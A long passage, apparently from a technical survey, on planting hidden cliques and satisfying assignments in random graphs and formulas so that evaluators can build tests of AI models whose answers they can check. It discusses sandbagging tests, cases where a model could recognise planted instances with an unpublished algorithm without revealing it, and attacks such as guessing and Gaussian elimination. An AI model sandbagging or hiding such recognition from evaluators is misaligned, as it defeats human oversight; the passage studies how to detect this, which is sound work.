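The square-root threshold comes from the ratio *k*²/*n*. With *D* fixed, the *N*ᵥ don't depend on *n*, so the sum tends to 0 whenever *k* is much smaller than √*n*. No polynomial of that degree can then distinguish the two kinds of graph. If *k* is much larger than √*n*, single edges alone contribute about ½(*k*²/*n*)², which grows without limit.

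The same conclusion holds when *D* is a fixed multiple of log *n*, provided *k* ≤ *n*^(1/2−ε). The factor (*k*²/*n*)ᵛ is then at most *n*^(−2ε*v*). The bound *N*ᵥ ≤ 2^(*v*(*v*−1)/2) shows that this factor offsets *N*ᵥ for small *v*, and the bound *N*ᵥ ≤ *v*^(2*D*) shows the same for large *v*. This case matters because researchers usually treat polynomials of degree around log *n* as a stand-in for all polynomial-time algorithms.

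That last step is a conjecture, and Wein discusses in his survey how far such bounds count as evidence of hardness. A later section covers counterexamples from other planted problems. For planted clique, the predictions match the best known algorithms. In *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs*, Huleihel (2026) gives a matching bound for recovery, showing that polynomials of degree O(log *n*) fail to locate the clique, even approximately, when *k* is much smaller than √*n*. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) extends the low-degree bounds for detection to graphs with several planted cliques.

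These four families are not fully independent. For example, the low-degree method grew out of the proof of the sum-of-squares bound, and one theorem connects it to statistical queries. An algorithm that worked in an unfamiliar way could fall outside all four.

### Detection, recovery and the edge count

Finding a planted clique is enough to detect it, but the converse is less obvious. In *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved that the conjecture about finding cliques holds if and only if the conjecture about detecting them does. An efficient detector for cliques somewhat below √*n* would therefore lead to an efficient finder. Earlier reductions from finding to detecting required either a nearly perfect detector or a large loss in clique size.

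Their equivalence covers reliable detection, but doing better than chance is easy, as the twelve-vertex example showed, and stays possible at every size. Planting adds about *k*²/4 edges, while the edge count of a null graph has a standard deviation of about *n*/√8, so counting edges gives an advantage proportional to *k*²/*n*. With *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 50, planting adds about 612 edges against a standard deviation of about 3,536, for an advantage of about 0.07. On a set of fifty graphs that are either all planted or all null, the total edge count gives an advantage of about 0.46.

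So planted cliques never meet the strict cryptographic standard of a negligible advantage. Specialists missed this in a conjecture published in 2022, which stated that no efficient algorithm has an advantage greater than 1/*n*. Hirahara and Shimizu point out that the edge count refutes the conjecture. This invalidated the results built on it until Hirahara and Shimizu supplied a corrected version.

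They also show that if the planted clique conjecture is true, the edge count is essentially the best efficient detector, because no polynomial-time algorithm improves on *k*²/*n* by a factor of *n*^γ for any fixed γ > 0. This result assumes that each vertex joins the clique independently with probability *k*/*n*. Their bound is weaker when the clique has exactly *k* vertices. An evaluator who accepts the conjecture can thus take ε to be roughly *k*²/*n* per graph, and should set the number of graphs in a test accordingly.

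The bound *p* ≤ *q* + ε, with ε around *k*²/*n*, is correct but very loose for finding the clique. Under the conjecture, the probability that a polynomial-time algorithm recovers the clique falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*, and the same holds for finding any clique even slightly larger than 2 log₂ *n*. Hirahara and Shimizu place refutation in a separate group of equivalent statements.

They also show that the planted clique conjecture amounts to the claim that finding a large clique is hard in the worst case among graphs that no short program can generate. They call the conjecture stronger and less widely believed than the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithms.

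### Faster algorithms at the threshold

The conjecture leaves open how hard it is to find cliques of size λ√*n* for a fixed λ below 1. Kunisky and Mao's September 2026 paper gives the best known trade-off between λ and running time, and its main method follows directly from the low-degree calculation.

With *k* = λ√*n*, a family of patterns contributes terms of the form (*N*ᵥ/*v*!) λ²ᵛ, where *N*ᵥ is the number of patterns in the family on *v* labelled vertices. For trees, which are connected patterns without closed loops, *N*ᵥ = *v*^(*v*−2), so *N*ᵥ/*v*! grows roughly like *e*ᵛ. The terms therefore behave like (*e*λ²)ᵛ, which grows with *v* exactly when λ is above 1/√*e* ≈ 0.61. This is the threshold of the message-passing algorithm, which in effect counts trees. Connected graphs of treewidth at most 2 form a richer family that allows some loops. For them, *N*ᵥ/*v*! grows like 9.073ᵛ, which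 lowers the threshold to 0.332.

Adding up all these patterns fast enough is difficult. Kunisky and Mao colour the vertices at random and count only the patterns whose vertices all have different colours, which lets them build the sum piece by piece. They also express parts of the calculation as matrix multiplication, which has fast algorithms.

A second way to find smaller cliques, from Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, is to guess a few members, keep only the vertices adjacent to all of them, and search there. Each correct guess removes half of the vertices outside the clique but keeps the clique, so λ grows by a factor of about √2. A random guess of *s* vertices falls entirely inside the clique about once in every *n*^(*s*/2) attempts, up to a constant factor that depends on λ. Kunisky and Mao process many guesses at once, again using matrix multiplication.

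| Ratio λ = *k*/√*n* | Clique size at *n* = 10,000 | Previous running time | Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 61 | *n*^2.00 | *n*^2.00 |
| 0.429 | 43 | *n*^2.50 | *n*^2.04 |
| 0.332 | 33 | *n*^3.00 | *n*^2.37 |
| 0.215 | 21 | *n*^3.50 | *n*^2.79 |

The best bound Kunisky and Mao had on the matrix multiplication exponent was 2.37. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results that an internal OpenAI model proved, includes one that lowers this bound to 9/4, so cliques of size 0.332√*n* can now be found in about *n*^2.25 steps.

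These results are consistent with the conjecture. As λ shrinks, the exponent in these bounds grows roughly like log₂(1/λ), so a bound with any fixed exponent covers only cliques whose size is at least some fixed multiple of √*n*.

### The state of the conjecture

As of December 2026, the conjecture has been neither proved nor refuted. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, there would be a fast way to find large cliques in every graph, including random ones. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which explains the question using a 300-person clique among Facebook users.

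In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that 3-SAT (satisfiability with three variables per clause) takes exponential time in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists several lower bounds for finding cliques in arbitrary graphs that depended on the hypothesis and are now unsupported, though not necessarily false. The planted clique conjecture isn't known to follow from the hypothesis, so it still stands, but an evaluator should probably trust any unproved hardness assumption somewhat less than they would have a year ago. The theoretical computer science results in *OpenAI Math Collection*, which run to October 7, include no entry on planted clique. Its absence is weak evidence about how the conjecture would hold up against a serious attempt,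 since nobody has said whether the model tried it.

Cryptographers still build on the conjecture. In November, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) published *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, which presents a public-key encryption scheme that is secure if two problems are hard: planted clique, and noisy *k*-LIN, which involves sparse linear equations with some of the answers corrupted. The scheme requires planted clique to resist algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time, but only for one clique size *n*^δ with δ below ½, such as δ = 0.001. They report that no known polynomial-time algorithm detects cliques much smaller than √*n* with a constant advantage. They also note that other researchers found a polynomial-time attack that broke an earlier encryption scheme by Hudoba, which hid a clique in a modified random graph. So an evaluator who changes the standard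 way of generating the graph, perhaps to make it look more natural, can't assume that the problem is still hard.

### A graph with 10,000 vertices

Suppose an evaluator plants a clique of 50 vertices in a graph with 10,000 vertices. No clique of that size would occur by chance, and 50 is half of √*n*, so the instance falls in the range usually described as hard.

Simple statistics fail on a graph of *n* = 10,000 vertices with a planted clique of *k* = 50. Belonging to the clique gives a vertex about 25 extra neighbours, which is half a standard deviation. The largest eigenvalue doesn't reveal the clique. The low-degree sum for these values, including every pattern on up to eight vertices, is about 0.09, so planting the clique shifts any statistic built from those patterns by at most about 0.3 standard deviations.

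Guessing members of the clique works much better. The table shows what remains after correct guesses, and how many sets of mutually adjacent vertices one must try, on average, to find one inside the clique.

| Members guessed | Vertices left | Clique members left | Ratio *k*/√*n* | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 5,020 | 49 | 0.69 | 200 |
| 2 | 2,540 | 48 | 0.95 | 20,000 |
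| 3 | 1,290 | 47 | 1.31 | 1.1 million |

A single correct guess raises the ratio above the message-passing threshold of 0.61, though that threshold is asymptotic and might not hold exactly on 5,000 vertices. With three correct guesses, even the plain spectral method should work, because the largest eigenvalue would be about 74 instead of 72, and on null graphs of that size it varies by only a few tenths. Wrong guesses do no harm, since anyone can check whether the result is a clique. A model that can write and run programs could probably find this clique within an ordinary computing budget.

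Planting a smaller clique helps less than one might hope. If the clique has 25 vertices, only a few more than the largest cliques that occur by chance, guessing six of them correctly leaves about 175 candidates, 19 of which are in the clique. A clique that large relative to the remaining graph is easy to find. Guessing six members correctly takes about 2 × 10¹¹ tries, which is too many for a laptop but feasible for a large computing cluster.

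The asymptotic theorems don't settle what happens at this size. The ratios in Kunisky and Mao's results suggest that an algorithm taking fewer than *n*^2.8 steps can find nearly every clique too large to occur by chance in a 10,000-vertex graph. But their proof that pattern-counting works uses patterns with at most log *n*/(5 log log *n*) vertices, which for *n* = 10,000 is less than one vertex. The conjecture that every polynomial-time algorithm fails once *n* is large enough doesn't apply either, because it doesn't specify how large, and for any fixed *n* there is a search that finishes in a fixed time.

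A larger graph gives an evaluator more security but makes a bigger file. The 10,000-vertex graph already takes about 50 million bits, or 6 megabytes, so a model would have to receive it as a file and analyse it with code. A graph with a million vertices takes about 62 gigabytes. If 50 of those vertices are planted, the ratio is 0.05, and an attacker needs six correct guesses to raise it to 0.35, just above Kunisky and Mao's 0.332. Even if their algorithm worked perfectly on the roughly 16,000 vertices that remain, this attack would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries. Cryptographers choose key lengths in the same way, by estimating how much computation the best known attack needs, and evaluators would have to repeat the estimate whenever someone finds a better algorithm.

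## Hiding satisfying assignments in random formulas

A hard random formula with 10,000 variables takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, far less than a graph with 10,000 vertices. Formulas also give an evaluator more control, because there are many ways to build clauses around a secret solution, and some hide it much better than others.

### The satisfiability threshold

In *k*-SAT, every clause contains *k* literals, each a different variable or its negation. The 3-SAT clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" rules out one combination of values: x₁ false, x₂ true, x₃ false. To draw a clause from the null distribution, pick *k* variables at random and negate each independently with probability 1/2.

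The clause density α is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables *n*. Any given assignment satisfies a random 3-SAT clause with probability 7/8, so a formula has 2ⁿ(7/8)^(α*n*) solutions on average. This average tends to 0 only when α is above 5.19, but solutions disappear at a lower density. Nearly every large random formula has a solution below this threshold, and nearly none does above it. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) gives the threshold as 4.27 for 3-SAT and 9.93 for 4-SAT. These values come from the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that mathematicians have only partly justified. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a 2015 proof that a sharp threshold exists for sufficiently large *k*.

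Between 4.27 and 5.19 clauses per variable, the average number of solutions is misleading because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull it up. This unevenness also makes it hard to plant a solution in a 3-SAT formula undetectably.

### How naive planting gives itself away

The obvious way to plant a solution is to choose a secret assignment, draw random clauses, and discard those the assignment violates. A clause on three given variables has eight possible patterns of negation. The assignment violates one of them, and the other seven are equally likely. Of those seven, three have one literal that is true under the secret assignment, three have two, and one has three. In total, 12 of the 21 literals are true, so a literal agrees with the secret assignment with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2.

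At 4.2 clauses per variable, a variable appears 12.6 times on average, 7.2 times with the sign that agrees with the secret and 5.4 times with the other. Setting each variable to its more frequent sign, and tossing a coin for ties, matches the secret on about 69% of the variables. At 20 clauses per variable, it matches on about 87%. The resulting assignment usually isn't a solution, but it gives a search program a good starting point.

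A detector can work without the planted assignment by comparing signs between pairs of appearances of the same variable. The signs match half the time in a null formula and (4/7)² + (3/7)² ≈ 51% of the time in a planted one. At this density there are about 79*n* such pairs, so planting raises the number of matches by about 0.18√*n* standard deviations, or 5.7 for a formula with 1,000 variables.

*Optimal Testing for Planted Satisfiability Problems* (Berthet, 2014) gives a polynomial-time test that detects naive planting at the best rate any test can achieve, so detecting naive planting has no statistical-computational gap. The test needs only about √*n* clauses, roughly the number at which variables start to recur. A capable model could run this sign count in a few lines of code.

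### Quieter clauses

To remove this trace, the evaluator has to change the proportions of clauses with one, two or more true literals. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, describe a general scheme that covers most earlier methods:

1. Choose a secret assignment at random.
2. For each clause, choose *k* variables at random.
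3. Draw a pattern of *k* truth values from a fixed distribution *D* that never produces "all false".
4. Negate variables as needed, so that the literals have those truth values under the secret.

Naive planting makes all 2ᵏ − 1 allowed patterns equally likely. A method that hides the assignment better chooses *D* so that the truth values in any small group of literals look like independent fair coin tosses. The *distribution complexity* *r* is the size of the smallest group whose truth values don't look like this. Formally, let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the literal in position *i* is true and −1 if it is false. Then *r* is the size of the smallest non-empty set of positions for which the product of the *y*ᵢ has a non-zero average under *D*. Naive planting has *r* = 1 because each literal is more likely to be true than false.

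Feldman and colleagues give this example for 4-SAT, with *r* = 3:

| True literals | Number of patterns | Probability of each pattern | Total | Total in a null formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 3/32 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

On average, two of the four literals are true, so single literals are unbiased. The average product of a pair is −1/3 in clauses with two true literals, 1 in clauses with four, and 0 in the rest. The overall average is 3/8 × (−1/3) + 1/8 × 1 = 0, so pairs are unbiased too. The average product of three literals is 1/4, so a trace of the hidden assignment remains in triples.

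To use that trace, a detector has to find the same three variables together in more than one clause. A formula with *m* clauses has about *m*²/2 pairs of clauses, and each pair shares *r* variables with probability proportional to 1/*n*ʳ. Pairs that share *r* variables therefore begin to appear when *m* is around *n*^(*r*/2). For *r* = 1 this gives √*n*, as in the sign count.

Feldman and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which work from averages over the clauses. If each query can sort clauses into up to about *n*^(*r*/2) categories, such an algorithm needs about *n*^(*r*/2) clauses, up to logarithmic factors, even to distinguish planted formulas from null ones. With yes-or-no queries, it needs about *n*ʳ. They also give an algorithm for *r* of at least 2 that recovers the secret from about *n*^(*r*/2) log *n* clauses, in time proportional to the number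 of clauses. Since *r* can't exceed *k*, the barrier is at most about *n*^(*k*/2) clauses.

For the 4-SAT example with 10,000 variables, *n*^(3/2) is a million clauses, or 100 per variable. That is about ten times the satisfiability threshold, which leaves a wide range where the planted formula has a solution and null formulas don't. But the theorem guarantees only about 1,300 clauses at this size, assuming its unspecified constant is 1 and each query has a million categories. A formula at the threshold has 99,300. An evaluator who relies on the million-clause figure is extrapolating from the behaviour of very large formulas.

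### Parity and Gaussian elimination

The maximum, *r* = *k*, is possible only if every clause has an odd number of true literals, up to noise. In 3-SAT this means one or three. An odd number is never zero, so the secret satisfies every clause. No single literal or pair of literals shows any bias.

But a clause that must have an odd number of true literals is also a linear equation. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. If "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" has an odd number of true literals, then x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ is odd, so x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is even. Every clause gives an equation of this kind, and Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves the system in about *n*³ steps for *n* variables. For 1,000 variables, that is about a billion simple operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

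Elimination also detects a planted assignment, because at 4.2 clauses per variable a null formula yields 4.2*n* random equations in *n* unknowns, which have a common solution with probability at most 2^(−3.2*n*). The clauses that best resist statistical queries therefore offer no protection against a model that tries linear algebra.

Even a little noise makes elimination fail because it adds many equations together. If each equation is wrong with probability η, a sum of *s* of them is right with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2η)ˢ). With η = 1%, a sum of 100 equations is right only 57% of the time, and a sum of 1,000 is right almost exactly half the time.

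Berthet and Ellenberg (2019), in *Detection of Planted Solutions for Flat Satisfiability Problems*, study a way of adding noise that they call *light planting*. With probability π, each constraint is drawn so that the secret assignment satisfies it. Otherwise, it is drawn from the null distribution. They analyse *k*-FLAT, a generalisation of *k*-SAT. A 3-SAT clause rules out the assignments that give three particular variables three particular values. A 3-FLAT constraint rules out the assignments that give three sums of variables three particular parities, a set known in geometry as a flat.

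They connect light planting to *learning parity with noise*, the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from random parity equations, some of which are wrong. Their reduction turns each noisy equation into a constraint:

1. Take an equation that says a certain sum of the secret bits has parity *b*.
2. Choose *k* − 1 other sums at random, with a random parity for each.
3. Rule out every assignment that gives the original sum the opposite parity and also matches all *k* − 1 others.

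If an equation is correct, the secret remains a possible solution. Equations that are each wrong with probability η produce a lightly planted instance with π = 1 − 2η, while equations with uniformly random right-hand sides produce a null instance. An efficient detector for lightly planted *k*-FLAT would therefore yield an efficient algorithm for learning parity with noise. The best algorithms Berthet and Ellenberg cite for that problem take 2^O(*n*/log *n*) steps. Without the noise, a form of Gaussian elimination detects the planted solution from about *n*ᵏ constraints by treating each product of up to *k* variables as a new unknown.

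This result is for *k*-FLAT. Light planting wouldn't hide the assignment in naive 3-SAT, because it only multiplies the excess of matching signs by π², which leaves 96% of the excess when π = 0.98. An evaluator therefore needs both balanced clauses and noise.

A drawback of light planting is that the secret assignment no longer proves that the formula has a solution. With 2% random clauses in 3-SAT, the secret assignment violates about 0.25% of all clauses, or about 10 out of 4,200. The evaluator would have to ask for an assignment that violates at most, say, 20 clauses.

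### Noise that keeps the solution

The alternative is to add a few clauses that break the parity rule but that the secret assignment still satisfies. In 3-SAT, these clauses have exactly two true literals and make up a share *t* of the formula. Single literals stay unbiased only if a share 3/4 − *t*/2 of all clauses has one true literal and a share 1/4 − *t*/2 has three. The complexity drops from 3 to 2, but every clause remains satisfied.

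Krzakala and colleagues calculate the density, in clauses per variable, at which belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm, begins to find the planted solution. For 3-SAT, their formula reduces to 3/(8*t*²), which is about 9.4 when *t* = 20%. Random formulas have no solutions above a density of 4.27, so between these densities the only solutions are close to the planted one, and belief propagation can't find them.

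The share can also be too small. With *t* = 1% and 1,000 variables, an attacker who picks 1,000 equations at random will get only correct ones about once in 23,000 tries. At *t* = 20% this attack is hopeless. Krzakala and colleagues describe formulas from this intermediate region, and a closely related earlier family, as the hardest satisfiable ones they know of.

Earlier work shows that testing with only a few solvers can be misleading. Achlioptas and colleagues hid an assignment together with its exact opposite, which forces every clause to have one or two true literals, so *t* = 50%. Neither complete solver they tried could solve formulas with about 1,000 variables near the satisfiability threshold. But by the formula above, belief propagation begins to detect this plant at only 1.5 clauses per variable. Three solvers, including a message-passing one, failed on a later 3-SAT design, but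 Krzakala and colleagues point out that simulated annealing, a random search that accepts bad moves less often as it runs, solves it easily.

Feldman and colleagues conjecture that when any fixed fraction of the clauses is random, every polynomial-time algorithm needs about *n*^(*r*/2) clauses to detect the planted assignment. An earlier version of the conjecture added no such noise and was meant to exclude Gaussian elimination by ruling out only patterns close to linear equations. Applebaum and Lovett disproved that version with an algorithm that fixes some of the variables and then uses elimination on the rest.

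### Planting many solutions

All the schemes so far plant one solution, except the one that plants a pair of opposites. In June 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues showed how to plant many solutions at chosen distances from each other, where distance is the number of variables on which two solutions differ. They argue that nearly identical solutions make a poor test because some search methods can exploit the similarity.

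The scheme of Feldman and colleagues can't do this in general, because it chooses truth patterns regardless of which variables the clause contains. If a second solution differs from the secret on exactly *k* variables, some clause will eventually contain exactly those variables, or a similar set, with signs that the second solution violates. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore let the signs depend on the variables.

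They use a *binary linear code*, a set of bit strings in which the sum of any two strings, taken bit by bit without carrying, is also in the set. A [*k*, *t*, *r*] code has 2ᵗ strings of length *k*, and any two of them differ in at least *r* places. Here *t* no longer means the share of clauses with two true literals. The whole code can be generated from *t* of its strings, called rows. The construction works as follows:

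1. Choose up to 2ᵗ − 1 assignments with the desired distances, pick a random set of variables, and flip those variables in every assignment. This hides the assignments but preserves the distances.
2. For each clause, choose *k* variables at random.
3. Take the first row of the code, which marks some of the *k* positions. Split the assignments into two groups, according to whether they have an even or odd number of true variables at the marked positions.
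4. Require the clause's signs to agree with every assignment in the larger group at an odd number of the marked positions. An odd number can't be zero, so the whole group satisfies the clause.
5. Repeat with the next row for the assignments that remain. Each row takes care of at least half of them, so none are left after *t* rows.
6. Choose the signs at random from all patterns that meet these *t* requirements.

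Because any two strings in the code differ in at least *r* places, any *r* − 1 signs in a clause look like independent coin tosses. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms then face the same *n*^(*r*/2) barrier as with a single solution. Some standard codes show the trade-off for clauses of seven literals:

| Code | Solutions one can plant | Barrier for statistical queries |
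|---|---|---|
| [7, 1, 7] | 1 | *n*^3.5 |
| [7, 3, 4] | 7 | *n*² |
| [7, 4, 3] | 15 | *n*^1.5 |
| [7, 6, 2] | 63 | *n* |

The proof covers only statistical queries. Ahmadi and colleagues leave low-degree polynomials for future work and concede that methods based on Gaussian elimination can solve these formulas unless the maker adds noise. A separate worst-case theorem in the paper assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, but the planting results don't depend on the hypothesis.

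### When random instances have solutions of their own

Above the satisfiability threshold, solving a formula reveals the planted assignment, as it does with planted cliques. Below the threshold, a planted assignment might be undetectable even with unlimited computation.

*Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions* (Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan, 2008) explains when this could work. We can picture a table with a row for every assignment, a column for every formula, and a mark wherever the assignment satisfies the formula. Naive planting picks a random row and then a random mark in it. Drawing a random formula and then one of its solutions picks a random column and then a random mark in it. By symmetry, every row has the same number of marks. If every column did too, both procedures would pick each mark with the same probability.

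The columns differ because some formulas have more solutions than others. A formula with *Z* solutions is *Z*/E[*Z*] times as likely under naive planting as under the null distribution, where E[*Z*] is the average number of solutions under the null. A plant is therefore well hidden when nearly all random instances have about the same number of solutions.

Graph colouring comes close to this. The task is to give each vertex one of *c* colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. One plants a colouring by colouring the vertices at random and then adding random edges only between vertices of different colours. For large *c*, Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan prove that the logarithm of *Z* is nearly always close to the logarithm of its average, as long as the average number of edges at each vertex stays just below 2*c* ln *c*, where colourings cease to exist.

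They derive a transfer theorem from this. If a property fails for planted graphs with probability below e^(−*f*(*n*)), where *f* is a certain function that grows more slowly than *n*, then it almost never fails for random graphs. They meant the theorem for studying random solutions, and it is weaker than contiguity. It rules out a detector that is nearly always right about random graphs only if the detector misses planted graphs with probability below e^(−*f*(*n*)), so a detector that misses one planted graph in a million could still exist.

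For *k*-SAT the guarantee is weaker still. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan show that *Z* is typically smaller than its average by an exponential factor. Their transfer theorem for naive planting therefore requires a failure probability below about e^(−*k*2^(3−*k*)*n*), which for *k* = 10 is e^(−0.078*n*). The sign count can detect naive planting reliably without contradicting the theorem, because its error probability can be above this threshold.

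*Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) uses the cavity method to predict that planted and random colouring instances are equivalent up to the *condensation* point, beyond which a few clusters contain most of the solutions. In experiments with five colours and 100,000 vertices, a local search program performed the same on both kinds of graph. At the time, mathematicians had proved the equivalence only up to an average degree of 3.83 for three colours and 7.81 for four. The 2018 work on the replica symmetric phase, described earlier, proves full contiguity for a class of such problems.

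Krzakala and Zdeborová's argument requires that the local constraints on each variable don't favour any one value. This condition holds for colouring, for two-colouring hypergraphs (where an edge can join more than two vertices and must contain both colours), and for certain problems on regular graphs. It fails for ordinary *k*-SAT, where a variable that appears mostly unnegated is more likely to be true.

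Balanced clauses remove this preference. Krzakala and colleagues predict that one such scheme makes planted *k*-SAT formulas equivalent to ordinary random ones up to the densities in the second column:

| Literals per clause | Planted and random equivalent up to | Random formulas have solutions up to | Belief propagation finds the secret above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 8.40 | 9.93 | 10.91 |
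| 5 | 19.30 | 21.12 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 111.1 |

These values, which are also predictions of the cavity method and not theorems, suggest different formulas for different tests. A 5-SAT formula with 25 clauses per variable almost certainly has no solutions except those near the planted one, which belief propagation can't find, so it suits a test of whether a model falsely claims that no solution exists. A sandbagging test could use 3-SAT below 2.99 clauses per variable, where simulated annealing finds a solution in time proportional to *n* and a success doesn't indicate that a solution was planted. Colouring has a similar range, because simple algorithms succeed up to an average degree of about *c* ln *c*, half the maximum.

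### A plant hidden from every detector

For *k*-FLAT, an evaluator can go beyond asymptotic statements and calculate a guarantee. The symmetry of the problem treats all pairs of different assignments alike, and a random constraint spares both members of a pair with probability slightly below (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)². It follows that E[*Z*²] ≤ E[*Z*]² + E[*Z*]. Combined with Berthet and Ellenberg's bound on the total variation distance, this gives

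TV ≤ ½√(E[*Z*²]/E[*Z*]² − 1) ≤ 1/(2√E[*Z*]).

For 3-FLAT with 100 variables and 200 constraints, the average number of solutions is 2¹⁰⁰(7/8)²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸, so no detector, however powerful, has an advantage above 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With fifty such instances, the advantage is still below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

A model that can run programs could still solve such a formula. It could pick one of the three sums in each of the first 100 constraints, use Gaussian elimination to find an assignment that gives all of these sums the safe parity, and check whether the assignment satisfies the other 100 constraints. Each attempt succeeds with probability roughly (7/8)¹⁰⁰, so the model should need about 630,000 attempts on average. If the model failed, an evaluator who knew it could write such a program would have good reason to suspect sandbagging.

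Planting adds almost nothing to this test, though, because the probability that a random instance of this size has no solution is below 10⁻¹⁸. It adds more near the threshold. With 500 constraints, random instances have only about 13 solutions on average and up to 8% of them might have none, so the evaluator must plant a solution to be certain that one exists. But the bound on a detector's advantage rises to 0.14, and the elimination method would need more than 10²³ attempts.

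## How well the hardness assumptions hold against the models being tested

The guarantee for 3-FLAT comes from counting solutions, so no new algorithm can weaken it. Planted cliques and most quietly planted formulas, however, stay hidden only if the model under test has no better algorithm than the published ones. AI models now discover algorithms. For example, an internal OpenAI model proved the matrix multiplication bound that sped up the search for planted cliques. A model with an unpublished algorithm could recognise plants that everyone else believes are hidden, and its answers might not reveal that it had done so.

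### What a lower bound leaves open

A reduction would be stronger evidence than these lower bounds, each of which covers only one family of algorithms. A reduction shows that anyone who could solve the problem could also solve one that researchers already believe to be hard. But for random instances, it also has to turn one distribution into another, which is difficult even for closely related problems. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody knows how to reduce refuting random 4-SAT formulas to refuting random 3-SAT formulas, even when both have many more clauses than variables.

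Researchers have therefore relied on a general rule that Samuel Hopkins proposed in 2018, the low-degree conjecture. Suppose that polynomials of degree (log *n*)^(1+*c*), for some *c* > 0, can't separate planted instances from null ones. The conjecture predicts that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so reliably either, under three conditions:

- The null distribution consists of independent fair coin tosses.
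- Relabelling the vertices doesn't change the planted distribution.
- The detector must still work after someone replaces a small fixed share of the entries with fresh coin tosses.

The noise condition is there to exclude Gaussian elimination, which beats low-degree polynomials on exact parity equations.

### Lattice reduction

For a long time, Gaussian elimination was the only known method that beat these lower bounds. Zadik, Song and colleagues found another in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021). In their simplest example, someone picks a secret direction *u* in *d*-dimensional space and generates random points. In every direction at right angles to *u*, a point's position follows a bell curve. Along *u*, it is exactly +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. The task is to recover *u* and the signs.

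The best earlier polynomial-time algorithms needed about *d*² points, and low-degree lower bounds suggested that this was the limit. Zadik and colleagues need only *d* + 1, which for *d* = 100 means 101 points instead of roughly 10,000. Their method works as follows:

1. Take *d* + 1 points *z*ᵢ. Because they lie in a *d*-dimensional space, there are numbers λᵢ, not all zero, for which Σ λᵢ*z*ᵢ = 0. Ordinary linear algebra finds them.
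2. Look at this equation along the direction *u*. The position of *z*ᵢ along *u* is its sign *x*ᵢ, so Σ λᵢ*x*ᵢ = 0. The unknown direction has dropped out, leaving only the signs to find.
3. Search for small whole numbers *x*ᵢ that satisfy the equation. Because the λᵢ are known to very high precision, practically nothing fits except the true signs or a multiple of them.
4. Use the signs to solve for *u*.

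The search in step 3 uses the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, or LLL, which finds short vectors in a lattice. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors.

The method fails if the positions along *u* are even slightly off ±1. Zadik and colleagues point out that a noisy version of one problem they solve is provably hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case for quantum computers.

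They also point out that planted clique doesn't meet the conjecture's noise condition, because replacing a small share of the edges with coin tosses destroys a clique. Even if the conjecture were true, it would only imply that a noisy version of the problem is hard, in which the planted vertices are densely but not completely connected. They have no specific reason to think that LLL could find planted cliques, but they also see no principled reason to infer from the low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds that the problem is hard.

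An evaluator could plant the noisy version. For example, they could plant a 50-vertex clique in a 10,000-vertex graph and then toss a new coin for 10% of all pairs, which removes about 61 of the clique's 1,225 edges. The evaluator then asks for 50 vertices with at least 90% of the possible edges among them. The planted set nearly always qualifies, and the chance that a null graph contains any such set is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

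The noise can only make detection harder, because anyone with a detector for the noisy version could add the noise to an ordinary planted clique and then run the detector. But the noise does little to stop the guessing attack described earlier, because a correct guess still keeps about 95% of the planted vertices and only half of the others.

### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

The conjecture is false even for noisy problems. Buhai and colleagues built their counterexample from Reed–Solomon codes, which store a message as the values of a polynomial over a finite set of numbers. If a polynomial of degree *m* has random coefficients, its values at any *m* + 1 points are independent and uniform, so a test that combines only a few entries at a time cannot distinguish these values from random ones. But *m* + 1 coefficients determine all the values, and decoding algorithms can recover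 the polynomial even when most of the values are wrong.

They wrote such values into a graph and shuffled the vertex labels. Low-degree polynomials have exactly zero advantage on these graphs up to degree *n*^(1−O(ε)), where ε is the share of entries replaced by noise, so the general form of the conjecture predicts that detection takes nearly exponential time. But an algorithm can detect the plant in *n*^O(log *n*) steps by trying every way of choosing and ordering about log *n* special vertices and running a decoder on each.

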